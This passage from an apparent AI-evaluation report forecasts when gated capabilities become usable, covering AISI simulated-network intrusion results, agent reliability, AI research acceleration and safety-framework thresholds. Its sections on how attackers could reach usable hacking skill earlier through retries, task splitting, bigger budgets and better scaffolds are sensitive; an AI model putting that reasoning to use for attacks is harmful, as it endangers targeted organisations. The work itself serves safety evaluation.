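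Mazeika and colleagues found poor quality in about 46% of the 2025 agents' work, missing or incomplete pieces in about 36%, and corrupt or unusable files in about 18%, with some overlap. Poor quality usually means that the agent lacked the skill, but a corrupt file may hide good work, which would be a case of gating. The agents therefore seem to have had both problems, and the skill check is only partly met.

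The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could also have happened without any gate opening suddenly. Suppose a project has 20 requirements, the client rejects the work if any one of them fails, and failures are independent. An agent would then finish 2.5% of projects if it met each requirement 83% of the time, and 41.3% if it met each one 96% of the time.

In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got about 21%, even though the two models were much closer on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 174 and 169. Fable 5.2 may have overcome a limit that matters for freelance projects but that most benchmarks don't test, such as being unable to check how a finished video or drawing looks.

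A simpler possibility is that the two scales differ. In the 20-requirement example, a score of 21% means meeting each requirement about 92% of the time, so a gain of three or four percentage points per requirement would double the score. A small lead in general ability could easily produce that gain.

The testing conditions also confound the comparison. Anthropic published the figures, and Fable 5.2 ran at a high effort setting. GPT-6 Astra might have scored higher in a scaffold that suited it. The scores also depend on the graders' standards, because accepting a project is partly a matter of taste. Anthropic may have trained Fable 5.2 on similar work. Simple favouritism is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra.

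To test whether a gate was involved, an evaluator could take the projects that GPT-6 Astra failed, repair only the broken files and missing pieces, and have clients judge the results again. If its score rose close to Fable 5.2's, the older model failed mostly because it didn't finish the work. Until someone does this, the index shows a large rise in usable capability but not its cause. Clients may also be slower to hire agents than the score suggests, since the index only measures success on a test.

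### Cyber tests

The best-documented case comes from simulated computer networks, because the testers record how far each model gets as well as whether it finishes. AISI's simulated corporate network has 32 stages. The table combines results that AISI published in March and April 2026.

| Model | Token budget per run | Average stages completed | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
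| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The average number of stages rose almost sixfold between GPT-4o and Opus 4.6, which were released about a year and a half apart, even with a small budget. An evaluator who looked only at the last column would have seen no progress. Opus 4.6's best run reached 22 stages, which became the average for Mythos Preview. A model's best run may therefore be a useful early sign of what the next model will do routinely.

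Of all these cases, the two rows for Opus 4.6 show the effect of a limit most clearly. The model's skills are the same in both, but it got about six stages further with ten times the budget.

Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had the same budget, so the budget doesn't explain the last improvement. Mythos Preview may have been better at staying on track, or it may have completed a stage that Opus 4.6 couldn't. These two explanations would produce different patterns. If a model had the same chance of passing each stage and stopped at its first failure, it would finish about 22% of its runs if it averaged 16 stages and about 46% if it averaged 22.

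Both models finished less often than that, as they would if a few stages were much harder than the rest. But the evidence is weak. A model with a 22% chance of finishing each run would fail all ten about 9% of the time, and one with a 46% chance would finish three or fewer about a quarter of the time. A better test would be to start Opus 4.6 just after the stage where it usually stopped. If it then finished as often as Mythos Preview, that single stage had been holding it back.

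These results also provide little evidence about attacks on well-defended organisations. The simulated network had no defenders who could notice an intruder and respond, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alert. The third check is therefore met only inside the simulation.

### Driving

Driverless cars show that a gated skill can become useful gradually. In 2005, five vehicles drove themselves around a 132-mile desert course in a race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google began its own project, which later became Waymo, in 2009. Waymo first offered the general public rides without a human driver in October 2020, and only in part of the Phoenix area.

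Reliability was the obvious gate for self-driving cars, and California required companies testing them there to report each disengagement, when a car's software handed over control or the test driver took it. Google's cars averaged about 1,200 miles between disengagements in the state's first report, which covered the period up to late 2015. Waymo's averaged about 11,000 miles in 2018 and about 30,000 in 2020, so the average doubled roughly every 13 months over the whole period.

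These figures measure reliability imperfectly, because companies had some freedom to decide what counted as a disengagement and where to test. Still, they show that the skill existed early and that the limit lifted over several years. The case passes the first two checks but clearly fails the third.

Part of the reason is that the cars had to be extremely reliable. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. By early 2020, after more than ten years of work, Waymo's cars had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, so a company could have had a safe enough car for years before it could prove it.

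Driving also has many gates. Suppose reliability doubles every year, a dense city needs eight times the reliability of a quiet suburb, and a snowy city needs 32 times as much as the suburb. Self-driving cars would become usable in the dense city three years after the suburb, and in the snowy city five years after the suburb. Use could start abruptly in each place, but total use would grow gradually.

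Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025. This fast growth came after 15 years of development, and each new area needed more cars, mapping and often permission from regulators. The software also improved throughout, allowing the cars to handle new situations, so reliability wasn't the only thing that changed.

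An evaluator should expect a gradual release like this when a use needs physical equipment, official approval or a different level of reliability in each place. Few of these constraints apply to someone who misuses a model to attack software. That person can run many copies at once, needs nobody's permission and doesn't have to prove that the method is safe. Harms that require a laboratory fall somewhere in between.

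### AI research

In AI research, the suspected gate is judgement, which includes choosing problems, recognising good ideas and deciding what a result means. Agents can already do much of the other work. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

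The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports figures that OpenAI published two months later. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so the rise may be partly because they learned what to delegate.

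In interviews, OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

If judgement is the only thing missing, this case fits the argument about the last missing ability, and execution is improving in the meantime. But an agent that fails more than half of the tasks that take a researcher a morning still needs to improve its execution as well as its choice of problems. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task OpenAI's agents can do reliably in real work also grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predicted.

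#### METR's judgement tasks

METR has tried to measure judgement directly. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks whose answers could not be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

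This supports the idea that judgement lags behind execution, but the models had improved. Faisal reports that METR placed Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation-design task, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There were too few such tasks to show how fast judgement is improving.

It is also unclear how much of the failure was due to poor judgement. METR's staff know which evaluations they already have and what they need next, and a capable outsider without that background might also have produced useless designs. Giving the models the background would be an assisted run. Giving the models' original brief to people new to METR would show how hard the task is without it.

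#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If poor judgement tightly limited research, better execution shouldn't speed it up much. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Their evidence included about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on a general index since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

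The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of analysis, and was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. It also relies on models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that anyone with only the public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, so an outside evaluator could miss the acceleration.

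METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

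Judgement could still be a limit despite this result, because people were supplying it. A company in which people choose the problems and agents do most of the work resembles a very large assisted run, so its results don't show what the agents could achieve alone.

People's judgement can also become the slowest part of the work. Suppose AI makes everything else almost instantaneous, while the tasks that need a person take as long as before. Research can then at most double in speed if those tasks used to take half of the total time, or become up to ten times as fast if they took 10%. Based on METR's figures, AI alone seems to have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (0.8 of the extra 0.9). On this simple model, work that AI doesn't speed up took at most 58% of the time beforehand. It might have taken much less, so we can't tell from the present speedup how close the limit is.

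METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, where judgement matters least.

#### TasteVal's contrary evidence

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a more favourable result for AI judgement, which it calls research taste. It tested one part of research taste, choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. On each of eight tasks, the model being tested described its experiments in words and a separate coding agent carried them out. Every model and all 24 human experts used the same agent, so differences in programming skill couldn't affect the comparison.

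Each participant could use 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. Efficiency was measured by how much of that time a model needed to match the best expert attempt on the task. If the expert needed 20 hours and the model matched the result in ten, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

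Whether growth sped up depends on the measure. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that, which looks like a gate opening. When Jaffe and Sherburn scored the same runs by how good the final result was, regardless of the time taken, performance doubled about every 15 months throughout.

Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert scores 0.80 after 10 hours, 0.95 after 20 and 1.00 after 40. A model that reaches 0.80 in 40 hours is a quarter as efficient as the expert, one that reaches 0.95 is half as efficient, and one that reaches 1.00 is equally efficient. The first doubling in efficiency takes a gain of 0.15 in the score, but the second takes only 0.05. Steady progress in scores can therefore look like rapid progress in efficiency as models approach the expert's level, and some of the break in December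 2025 may be a scoring artefact.

The tasks also left out some of the hardest judgements, because the researchers chose the problems and participants could check their progress against a fast, accurate score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and withheld the scores on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

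In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, Claude Fable 5.1 also rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. The best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. On a real project with no reliable score, an agent that rarely checks could spend a long time following up results that were only luck.

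None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' entries combined existing methods, 20% adjusted a standard recipe and 8% changed the structure of a known method. The tasks may not have called for invention, so the lack of new components doesn't necessarily mean that the models lacked originality.

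TasteVal and METR's tasks measure different kinds of judgement, so both results can be right. Models seem to be good at deciding what to try next when they are given a problem and a way to score attempts, but less good at deciding what is worth doing in the first place. If so, the gate is the narrower skill of choosing problems, and it would matter most to a company that wanted agents to run a research programme without people.

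A direct test would separate choosing research problems from working on them. Experts and models would each propose research questions, agents would work on all of them, and judges would rate the results without knowing who had proposed each question. If the agents did much better with the experts' questions, choosing problems would be the limiting skill. If the source of the questions made little difference, agents may already have the judgement they need, and better execution would lead directly to more research.

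### How the five cases compare

| Case | Skill measurable early | Limit measured lifting | Useful soon afterwards | Rivals fall short | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Partly | Partly, because time horizons also reflect skill | Probably | No | Gating is likely, but its share of the gain is unknown |
| Freelance work | Partly | No | Known only from test scores | No | A large rise with no gate identified |
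| Cyber tests | Yes | Yes, for token budget | Only in simulation | Partly | The strongest case, though Mythos Preview may also have had new skills |
| Driving | Yes | Yes, over several years | No | Partly | A gated skill that became useful gradually |
| AI research | Yes, for execution | Judgement has improved, but the evidence conflicts | Only with people supplying judgement | No | Undecided, and the gate may still be closed |

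## Estimating when a blocked skill will become usable

An evaluator who has found a gated skill can estimate when it will become usable from four numbers:

1. How often the model succeeds at the harmful part of the task in assisted runs.
2. The present value of the gating variable.
3. The value that the task requires, at the success rate the actor needs.
4. How fast the gating variable is growing.

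The first number shows whether there is anything to forecast. If the model fails at the harmful part even when someone supplies everything else, a longer time horizon won't make it dangerous. The other three numbers give the wait. If the gating variable doubles at a steady pace,

wait = doubling time × log₂(required value / present value).

The logarithm is the margin in doublings. If a skill has several gates, the evaluator has to estimate a date for each one, and the skill becomes usable on the latest of those dates.

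### A worked forecast

Suppose a harmful task would take a human expert 40 hours, and the actor needs a model that completes it 90% of the time. In assisted runs, the model almost never fails at the dangerous stages, so task length is the only limit. The model's 50% time horizon is 40 hours, and horizons double every 3.6 months. Faisal reports roughly this horizon for GPT-6 Astra and roughly this doubling time for the current trend.

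The model already completes half of such tasks, but to meet the actor's requirement, its 90% horizon has to reach 40 hours. The evaluator knows only the 50% horizon, so they need one of the three success curves described earlier to estimate the 90% horizon.

- With a constant hazard rate, the 90% horizon is ln(0.9)/ln(0.5), or 0.152, of the 50% horizon.
- With a Weibull curve, that ratio has to be raised to the power 1/*k*. For *k* = 0.6, the result is 0.043.
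- METR's curve first needs a value for β, which comes from the 80% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of a little under a fifth. If the ratio is exactly a fifth, β is ln(4)/ln(5), or 0.861. The 90% horizon is then (1/9)^(1/0.861), or 0.078, of the 50% horizon.

Dividing 40 hours by each ratio gives the 50% horizon that a future model would need. For the constant hazard rate, that is 40/0.152, or 263 hours. Going from 40 to 263 hours takes 2.7 doublings, or about ten months at 3.6 months per doubling.

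| Curve | 90% horizon today | 50% horizon needed | Doublings | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 6.1 hours | 263 hours | 2.7 | 10 months |
| METR's curve, β = 0.861 | 3.1 hours | 513 hours | 3.7 | 13 months |
| Weibull curve, *k* = 0.6 | 1.7 hours | 924 hours | 4.5 | 16 months |

Both curves give the same 50% horizon for today's model, but they differ in how much shorter a task must be before the model can do it reliably. Under the Weibull curve, the task must be 3.5 times shorter than under a constant hazard rate. That difference is 1.8 doublings of the horizon, or more than six months of progress. If horizons doubled every seven months, it would be about a year.

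All three calculations also assume that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. If the 50% horizon is growing faster than the horizons at higher success rates, the waits in the table are too short.

### How the actor changes the answer

The success rate the actor needs can matter more than the curve. The next table keeps everything else the same and applies an assumed horizon doubling time of 3.6 months to the past as well.

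| Success rate needed | Constant hazard rate | METR's curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 months ago | 13 months ago | 10 months ago |
| 50% | Now | Now | Now |
| 80% | In 6 months | In 8 months | In 10 months |
| 90% | In 10 months | In 13 months | In 16 months |
| 99% | In 22 months | In 28 months | In 37 months |

An attacker who can retry freely and needs only one success in ten attempts could have used an earlier model, whichever curve is right. An evaluator who forecasts only when models will reach a 90% success rate would miss this.

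The task may also not need 40 hours of unbroken work. In her March post, Cotra says that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project can usually be split into parts. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might complete projects of any size by dividing the work among themselves. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

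Splitting a task helps most if the actor can check each part. Under a constant hazard rate, today's model would complete a ten-hour quarter of the task 84% of the time, and all four quarters in a row 50% of the time. If the actor can check each quarter and retry it once, the success rate rises to 97.5% for each quarter and 90% for the whole task, so the actor no longer has to wait ten months. If each quarter is treated as a separate ten-hour task, the other two curves give success rates for the whole task of 80% and 76% with one retry per quarter, and over 90% with two. The figures with retries assume that retries are independent, which they often aren't.

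### Release gaps and lead time

Horizons grow in steps because the best available model changes only when someone releases a better one. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and announced Claude Mythos Preview two months after that. If releases come every two and a half months, each adds about 0.7 doublings to the horizon on average. In the worked example, the first release to cross the threshold would be the fourth from now under a constant hazard rate, the sixth under METR's curve and the seventh under the Weibull curve.

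The wait starts when the developer releases the model, but evaluators usually publish their measurements later. METR needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation. Its figure for Opus 4.6 came 15 days after release, and its figure for Mythos Preview came 31 days after the announcement. It skips some models. After its May update, its page still listed no horizon for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. Developers can also use a model internally for some time before they announce it, so outsiders may learn of a crossing late.

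The useful lead time is the time until the skill becomes usable, minus the time needed to measure it and respond. If a skill will become usable in ten months, measurement takes one month and building a new safeguard takes six, the developer has three months to decide whether to build it.

### Growth rates that change

The forecast depends on the growth rate of time horizons, which has changed several times. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The current doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If it returned to seven months, the three waits in the worked example would be 19, 26 and 32 months instead of 10, 13 and 16. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, the shortest and longest waits would fall to about 9 and 14 months.

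There is a reason to doubt that the present rate will simply continue. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025. She then works out how much AI must be helping:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. If only the algorithms are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
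2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In her simple model, where the two matter equally, researchers have to get four to nine times as much done.
3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so their output has to keep growing faster than before to hold the new pace. She guesses that AI now multiplies it about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12. Cotra stresses that her own figure is very uncertain, and it depends heavily on the assumed balance between labour and experiments. But the third step matters for any forecast. If AI is driving the current pace, progress will slow once AI's contribution to research stops growing, and speed up if that contribution grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. A constant doubling time falls between these two outcomes and may not last.

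The growth rate also has to come from tasks similar to the one being forecast. Naam estimates that 80% horizons on real work inside OpenAI are 33 times shorter than benchmark trends imply. Even if real-work horizons grew just as fast, starting 33 times lower would add five doublings, or 18 months, to a forecast. An evaluator should therefore use benchmark horizons only for harmful tasks that are about as tidy and easy to check as the benchmark tasks.

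### Releases that skip ahead

Some releases advance much further than the trend predicts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog post about Mythos Preview, estimates scores from Anthropic's graph of its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index: about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of eight points had previously taken about six months, but this one took two. Anthropic's own fitted trend implied that the jump was worth 8.6 months of earlier progress.

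The author converted the larger estimate into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which would take the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 87. One such release would use up the whole margin of 2.7 doublings that the worked example gives under a constant hazard rate. An evaluator who had forecast a ten-month wait would have had only two months.

On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a far shorter horizon for the same model. The forecast of about 16 hours was based on the relationship between general capability scores and METR's horizons, which had explained 98% of the variation among 14 earlier reasoning models. Yet the two forecasts differ by a factor of more than five, or almost nine months of progress at the current pace.

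METR's measurement of the 50% horizon could not show whether Donahue's forecast was right, because its tasks were too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours. The 80% horizon is better evidence. It was just over three hours, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relays a post by Ethan Mollick. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, this implies a 50% horizon of 15 or 16 hours, close to the forecast.

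It is also hard to tell a one-off jump from a faster trend. The blog post includes a scenario, which its author thought unlikely, in which horizons double every month after Mythos Preview and models can finish tasks that take a person 278 working weeks by the end of 2026. In November, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about one working week. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was already back on Anthropic's earlier trend. An evaluator who sees a jump should lower the margin immediately, because the new model exists, but should wait for more releases before changing the growth rate.

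### Gains after release

A model can also become more capable after its release, when people give it better software or a larger budget. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to measure such gains. They compared techniques that developers had added to finished models, including web browsing, step-by-step reasoning and choosing the best of many answers. For each one, they estimated how much more computing power it would have taken to train a model that did equally well without it.

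Toolformer was a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on some tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train, so on those tests the tools helped at least as much as a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% as much computing power as the original training.

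Most of the techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some as much as increasing it more than 20-fold. Fine-tuning typically took under 1% of the compute used for the original training, but some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. For instance, picking the best of 100 answers to a mathematics problem multiplied it by about 200.

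Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. Most of the gains were also specific to one kind of task, and nobody knew how well they would combine. Developers have since built several of the techniques into their models, so an evaluator can't count those gains again. For forecasting, the costs matter more than the gains, because few organisations can train a leading model but many can afford to improve one. A skill can therefore become usable between releases and without the developer's involvement. To allow for this, Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means starting protective measures before a model reaches a level known to be dangerous.

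An evaluator can include such gains by testing a model with several scaffolds and budgets and expressing the improvement in doublings of the model's horizon. In the worked example, a scaffold that doubled the horizon would shorten each wait by 3.6 months. In the cyber tests, Opus 4.6 got about six stages further through a simulated network with ten times the token budget. A skill that still looks blocked to the evaluator may therefore already be usable by an attacker with more money.

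### How recent forecasts turned out

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on past data from 38 models. They fitted each method to older models, predicted the scores of newer ones, and repeated this as they added more models. Predicting the best models' scores directly from their release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Predicting a general measure of ability from the date, and then the test score from that measure, was more accurate. The error was 9.5 points when the measure was ratings from users who compared models' answers, and 8.2 points when it was a combined score from other benchmarks.

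In February 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" used a method based on user ratings of models to forecast agents' scores for January 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, it predicted 54% for agents in a simple scaffold and 87% for the best available agents. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it predicted 55% and 66%, respectively.

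The two software forecasts differ by 33 points, far more than the typical error in the tests on past data. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had scored 33% in the simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one. Scaffold quality therefore mattered more than the error in the trend. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

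An August 2025 comment in tdo's thread provides a partial check. The commenter put the best score on SWE-bench Verified at 75%, up from about 64% that spring. That was roughly on course for 87% in January, but well short of the 85% by the end of August that the commenter said was required by *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress.

Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how quickly a careful estimate can go out of date. On 14 January 2026, the best measured 50% horizon was about five hours, for Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate the best would reach somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that horizons were now doubling faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40.

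Within weeks, METR roughly estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at half of Cotra's median forecast. The model had also solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, each at least once. By early March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The growth rate was the hardest part to estimate. Starting from Opus 4.5's task length of five hours in November 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about 18 hours by the end of 2026, while a 3.6-month doubling time gives about 60. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours includes only the first.

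The table compares her forecasts with others. The first row is a possibility that ryan_greenblatt had taken seriously, not his central forecast.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|
| ryan_greenblatt's fast case | 8 hours at 50% by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) |
| *AI 2027* | 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2025 | About 3 hours in May 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
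| Superforecasters, early 2026 | 3 to 4 hours at 80% by the end of 2026 | About 3 hours in May 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 | About 40 hours in November (GPT-6 Astra) |

On these figures, Cotra's January median was about three months of progress too low, and her March guess was about five months too high. This could still change because a newer model than GPT-6 Astra was out by November and METR had changed its tasks. The superforecasters' forecast was about seven months too late, *AI 2027* was at least five months too early, and the fast case for 2025 was about six months too early.

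Forecasts looking a year or less ahead missed by roughly three to seven months, some too early and some too late. Five forecasts are a small sample, and people may be more likely to write about the ones that went wrong. But the misses are large compared with the ten-month wait in the worked example.

### Forecasting a skill that has not appeared

If assisted runs show no skill, a trend in time horizons can't predict when one will appear. Developers might be able to predict it from what happens inside the model during training. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on induction, a simple ability to recognise a repeated sequence and continue it as before. A simpler pattern, attention to the previous word, usually forms first.

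Howe trained 30 tiny models on an artificial language, with identical settings except for the random numbers. Induction appeared between 5,650 and 7,400 steps into training. The simpler pattern passed a set threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of the way through training, and the runs formed it in almost exactly the same order as they developed induction. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but signalled induction only 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected the ability as it arrived.

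To test for false alarms, Howe trained other models that could not learn induction, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The warning sign never appeared in these runs. He then designed a language in which the simpler pattern was useful for another reason, and the warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where induction was impossible. When he also required early signs of induction in the model's behaviour, the false alarms disappeared, and the median notice was 1,900 steps.

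The best version of the rule gave no false alarms in 33 runs across the whole study, which is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%. The fixed interval of 975 steps also failed when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size (the amount of text per training step), which more than doubled the gap between the warning sign and induction. A proportional rule worked better. It predicted that induction would appear after about 1.19 times as many steps as the warning sign, and it held in all five runs of a new test.

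The study covers one ability in very small models, and Howe doesn't claim that the method works on leading ones. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous skills. Developers also usually train a leading model only once, so they have no failed runs to check for false alarms. The warning would also be short, since 15% of a four-month training run is 18 days. That might be enough time to schedule extra tests before release, but not to develop a new safeguard.

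### Giving a range and a probability

A single date doesn't show this uncertainty, so evaluators should report a range and the probability that the skill becomes usable before the next test. A rough method is to express every source of uncertainty in doublings. The figures below apply this method to the worked example, with the next test six months away. The figures are judgement-based estimates, and each uncertainty is one standard deviation.

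| Quantity | Best guess in doublings | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, given the three curves | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Error in the measured horizon | 0 | 1.0 |
| Growth over six months | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gain from better scaffolds and budgets | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second row reflects the uncertainty in recent measurements. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. ErnestScribbler estimates that errors in the human times could shift horizons by a similar amount, a factor of 2.3 or 1.2 doublings. The uncertainty in the third row covers doubling times from about 2.4 to 6.7 months.

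By the next test, growth and better software should have covered 2.2 of the 3.7 doublings, leaving 1.5. If the errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is also about 1.5 doublings. The skill will become usable before the test only if the combined error is at least one standard deviation in the dangerous direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance is about one in six.

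If the uncertainty about growth rises in proportion to time, the same method gives a 4% chance of crossing within three months. The central estimate is about 12 months, with an 80% range from about 5 to 32 months. The bell curve probably understates the chance of an early crossing, because it gives little weight to a single release that advances by almost three doublings.

The report should also state the conditions behind the forecast. For example, it might read, "An actor who needs 90% success on this 40-hour task, and can't check the work partway, will probably be able to use the skill in about 12 months (80% range: 5 to 32 months). The chance that this happens before the next test, in six months, is one in six. An actor who needs only 10% success can probably use it now."

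Evaluators can check these probabilities against what happens. If a team gives each of 12 skills with different gates a one-in-six chance of becoming usable before its next test, about two should do so. If five do, the team has probably underestimated either the growth rate or its own uncertainty.

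## Setting safety thresholds and retesting rules

A forecast that a skill will soon become usable matters only if someone has to act on it. The leading AI companies set their rules for acting in safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous, when the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted 12 companies with a published framework. California and European Union regulations now refer to such frameworks, so vague wording about what triggers a safeguard is now a legal matter too.

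### What prompts a new test

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The policy sets four thresholds for stronger safeguards: help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and automated research.

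These triggers are based on time and general capability. Earlier versions also used effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. Anthropic had to retest after a fourfold increase, and the first version called for a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one.

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer in October 2024. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) says that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions about buffers, and that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish a buffer. It expected that it might need quantitative predictions later, but saw little risk in going without them while capabilities improved smoothly with scale. Usable capability doesn't improve smoothly when skills are gated.

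A compute buffer also gives less warning when progress speeds up. In an example from the current policy, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, developers would use up a sixfold buffer in about ten months, and at twice the pace, in about five. A better scaffold can also open a gate without further training, so it might not use up any of the buffer.

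Anthropic has also changed what it commits to do at a threshold. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pausing development if it couldn't implement adequate safeguards. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone.

The threshold for automated research is unusual because Anthropic can declare it met based on a forecast. One way to meet it is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met in November because of what it expected from future models, a day after judging that its newest released model did not meet it. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration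 it expects or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

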